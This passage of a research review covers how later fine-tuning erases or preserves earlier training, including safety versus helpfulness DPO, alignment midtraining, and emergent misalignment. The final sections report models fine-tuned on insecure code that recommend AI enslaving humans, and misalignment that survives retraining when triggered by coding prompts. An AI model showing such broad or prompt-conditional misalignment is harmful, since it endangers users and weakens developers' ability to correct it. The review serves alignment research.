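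Replay is more dependable, though how much a model needs it depends on the earlier training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the base model's own correct maths solutions. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and the other saw 4,480 solutions once. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. One pass of ordinary instruction tuning cut the first copy's accuracy to 86.0% but left the second's unchanged. Mixing 6.25% of the original solutions into a gentler later stage prevented the damage. Even after a harsher stage had cut accuracy to 59.3%, five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the ability, so it had survived inside the model.

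### Four pairs of preferences

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tested how the relation between two training objectives affects what a model retains from the first. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one preference and then on another, using four datasets and both orders. The second stage used the final model from the first stage as its reference model.

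In the table, accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has become more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before any of this training. An accuracy of 50% means no overall change. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained only on the later preference.

| Dataset and order | Earlier preference, after stage 1 | Earlier preference, after stage 2 | Earlier preference, if only the later one is trained |
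|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 41.1% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 38.1% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 73.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 51.4% |
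| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.3% |

HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences have almost no prompts in common, and training on either one alone weakened the other. When the two were trained in sequence, the second stage partly undid the first, whichever preference came first. The earlier preference also weakened in HelpSteer2, which rates different qualities of an answer. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference for harmless answers is very strong, with an average DPO margin of 14.1 after the first stage, compared with 0.9 in HH-RLHF. Later helpfulness training did not weaken it, but helpfulness fell 10 points when harmlessness was trained second. UltraFeedback's preferences reward much the same answers, so each stage improved both.

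The last column shows the earlier preference's score after training on the later one alone. It is at least 73.5% in the three runs where the earlier preference survived and 51.4% or below in the five where it declined. This suggests an easy check before a second stage, which is to train the starting model on the new objective alone and measure the old one. But eight runs with one model and one seed are weak evidence for a general rule, and the scores come from the probabilities of fixed responses, so they don't show how the model's own answers changed.

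Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin for helpfulness rose from 0.62 to 1.23, even though accuracy fell. A minority of pairs must have gained a lot while many others fell. When measured by the difference in log-probability per token, 51% of the helpfulness pairs gained and nearly all the rest lost. Bhandari and colleagues call this redistribution.

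The changes also varied with how strongly the model had preferred one response in a pair. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training did the most damage to the helpfulness pairs on which the model had been most confident. In UltraFeedback, the pairs with the highest confidence gained the most. When honesty came second, they gained 0.81 per token, compared with 0.11 for the pairs with the lowest confidence.

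### Perpendicular gradients can still do damage

Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the losses come from drift or the lack of data from the earlier stage. They conclude that direct opposition between the two objectives is probably not the main cause, because the cosine between the objectives' gradients averaged close to zero during the second stage (between −0.007 and +0.028).

The measurement may miss some opposition between objectives, because a gradient from a small batch contains a lot of noise, which pulls any cosine towards zero. The cosine between gradients from two batches of the same objective would be a useful baseline, since it might be low too.

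Perpendicular gradients are also compatible with real damage. If the second stage moves the weights by d, the earlier loss L₁ changes by about

⟨∇L₁, d⟩ + ½ × dᵀHd

where ∇L₁ is the gradient of the earlier loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first term is zero when the movement is perpendicular to the gradient. The second can still be large if the loss curves steeply in that direction. Near a minimum of the earlier loss, the gradient is close to zero and H has no negative directions, so almost any movement that matters to the earlier objective makes it worse.

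Bhandari and colleagues also compared the direction of the second stage's weight change with the first stage's LoRA weights, and again found a right angle. But LoRA normally starts half of its matrices at random values, which have a total length of about 48.9 for a model and adapter of this size. The first-stage weights had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run, so the comparison was mostly with random starting values and is weak evidence about what the first stage had learned. Subtracting those values before comparing would fix this.

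### Safety training that survived

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that most of the effect of safety training survived later helpfulness training, which Plaut had expected to erase it. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools. Most requests are legitimate but leave out something important. For example, one asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the order, but after safety training it asked the user to confirm the new dose.

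Judge models scored safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3. Plaut collected 3,888 attempts from 27 models and paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He then ran DPO on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using three seeds and testing on held-out tasks. Two judges took turns, so that neither scored a model trained on its own ratings.

The four models were not very safe to begin with, scoring between 1.4 and 1.7 from one judge, so Plaut first trained them on safety and then on helpfulness. He measured how much of the safety gain survived by

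persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

If safety training alone gave a score of 2.5, helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, and safety training followed by helpfulness training gave 2.34, persistence would be 84%. Average persistence was also 84% at both values of β, with individual models ranging from 64% to 105%. When helpfulness training came first, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived at the lower β and 4% at the higher.

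The DPO reference can't easily explain this. It kept the model close to the safety-trained one during the second stage, but the first stage had the same kind of penalty and still changed the model much more. Plaut suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap in this setting, so safety training may leave a model near a local optimum for helpfulness. An agent that asks a sensible question typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, so it has little to gain from acting rashly.

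Two of the results fit this explanation poorly. If the objectives overlapped, helpfulness should also have survived safety training, but it did not. Across all the training runs, the models that gained most in safety lost most in helpfulness, with an R² of 0.77. Models trained on both scores together fell on the same trend line, even though the data included attempts that scored well on both.

A simpler possibility is that the helpfulness training was weak. The starting models already scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for helpfulness, which left little room for improvement. If that training did almost nothing, safety persistence would be close to 100% and helpfulness persistence close to zero, much as Plaut found. He doubts this explanation but says he has not ruled it out. Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF showed the same asymmetry, so the objective with the stronger training signal may tend to prevail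 regardless of training order.

### How 164 examples changed a trained motive

In alignment midtraining, developers continue pretraining a model on documents that describe how an AI system should behave, before it learns to act as an assistant. They hope that the later stages will build on these documents. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter, a list of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mentions price. Another described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew.

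The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens from one of the two sets, followed by general instruction data. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 demonstrations in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. In new cases where the right crew under the charter was not the cheapest, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the price model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

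After 2% of the demonstrations (164) were replaced with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The price model's rate fell to 46%, closer to an even split than a reversal.

The number is less surprising given that only 164 of the demonstrations bear on the choice between the motives, and these all favour the same motive. The other 8,028 fit either motive, so they give the model no reason to change its preference. Under the rule that SFT pulls a behaviour towards its rate in the data, the relevant rate is therefore 100%, the rate on prompts where the motives disagree, rather than 2%, the rate across all demonstrations. The rule also fits another test, in which a tenth of the demonstrations favoured the charter, a tenth favoured price, and both trained motives weakened.

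Ordinary chat tests did not reveal the change. The charter models trained with and without the 164 conflicting examples scored about equally well on knowledge of the charter, and stated a preference for rules over profit about equally often. The difference appeared only in their decisions. As the charter's crew became more expensive, the model trained without the conflicting examples kept following the charter, while the other stopped following it.

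Besides conflicting examples, the type of training that came last also mattered. In a test with a Gemma model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when SFT came last, but by only 8 when the last stage was RL without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

In another test, documents described eight rules of a fictional programming language, but the later demonstrations used only four. The model used the other four less as it trained on the demonstrations. It may have learned that correct code looks like the demonstrations. Most of these results come from one seed per condition, and the settings are much simpler than teaching a model the values that developers want midtraining to teach.

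### Fading with distance and with more RL

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test of midtraining in something closer to a production pipeline, using three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AI systems behave well, one was trained on similar documents in which they behave badly, and one skipped midtraining. All three then went through SFT and RL on maths, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

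On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. The gap was smaller on questions from a safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents. On five of seven chat tests, there was little difference between the models trained on documents showing good and bad behaviour, and both did at least as well as the model trained without documents. When the models acted as agents, their three average scores did not differ significantly.

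More RL had a larger effect than midtraining on these more distant tests, and it usually improved the scores. As RL continued, the models became better behaved on every chat test except one about blackmail. RL may not have caused all of the drop in midtraining's effect on more distant tests, because documents about one kind of situation may never have affected behaviour in others.

In one unexpected result, the model trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing than the model trained on good examples. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment failures more salient and so help the model learn good behaviour during RL.

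### Is emergent misalignment lost restraint?

Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as recommending that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

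Emergent misalignment could be a later stage undoing an earlier one. Chat models learn restraint after pretraining, and fine-tuning on insecure code may simply have removed it. An early post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, argued for this reading. In its main test, GPT-4o judged whether responses looked human or machine-written, and the fine-tuned model's answers seemed much more human. But ordinary fine-tuning might have the same effect. In the comments, a researcher on the original emergent misalignment paper asked for a comparison with a base model and with models trained on secure code.

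The lost-restraint reading makes three predictions that such a comparison could test:

- The insecure-code model should resemble the pretrained base model in harmless ways too, and should not behave worse than it.
- A model trained on secure code should have moved less towards the base model.
- Training the base model itself on insecure code should have little effect, because it has no post-training restraint to lose.

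In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) tested part of the first prediction on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The base model and the insecure-code model assigned similar probabilities to a harmful reply, both much higher than the instruction-tuned model's. In the deeper layers, the insecure-code model's activations also moved back towards the base model's along the direction that separates the base and instruction-tuned models.

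Both results are consistent with lost restraint, but almost as consistent with a new trait. A model that had acquired malicious tendencies would also assign the harmful reply a higher probability. Testing odd but harmless replies would help distinguish the two explanations, since a model reverting to its base should assign those a higher probability too. Measuring activations along one line can't detect anything new in other directions. This comparison of three models also had no secure-code control, so it can't test the second prediction.

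Giordani also compared the gradients from insecure code with those from the same code requested for educational purposes. Training on the educational version doesn't cause broad misalignment. After he subtracted their mean, the two sets of gradients often pointed in opposite directions. If that mean covered both datasets, subtracting it would by itself tend to produce this opposition, so the result is weak evidence that one dataset reverses alignment.

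Betley and colleagues tested the third prediction directly, and it failed. They trained one copy of the base Qwen2.5-Coder-32B model on insecure code and another on secure code. Only the copy trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and its rate was higher than that of the instruction-tuned model after the same training. Post-training is therefore not necessary for the effect, although the instruction-tuned model's lower rate could mean that post-training provides some resistance.

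There are two reasons for caution. First, the base models answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place each question inside a web program. Prompts like these, which resemble the training data, are known to bring out more misalignment. Second, base models refuse some harmful requests, so pretraining may have given them some restraint that training on insecure code could remove.

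In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment in models without safety training, and identified an internal feature for a toxic persona that strongly controls it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also usually keep refusing openly harmful requests, as Betley and colleagues found, whereas models trained to comply with such requests don't become broadly misaligned. So losing refusal and becoming misaligned are separate changes, at least in these models.

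It is less clear what the model acquires. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a lasting disposition, and reports that fine-tuning on a character changes behaviour across many situations while preserving general abilities. This is evidence against general damage as the cause. However, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that prompting a model to play an evil persona produced a different pattern from fine-tuning on insecure code, which is evidence against the idea that the model simply switches to an evil character.

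Further training can reverse most of the visible misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues restored aligned behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that some misalignment can remain under some prompts. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, it gave misaligned answers to the usual questions only 0.1% of the time. With a system prompt about coding, like the one in the insecure-code data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned.

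This fits a learned link between coding prompts and bad behaviour better than a general loss of restraint. It could also mean that the new restraint covers only prompts like those in the harmless examples. Repeating the second stage with coding prompts among those examples would help distinguish the two explanations.
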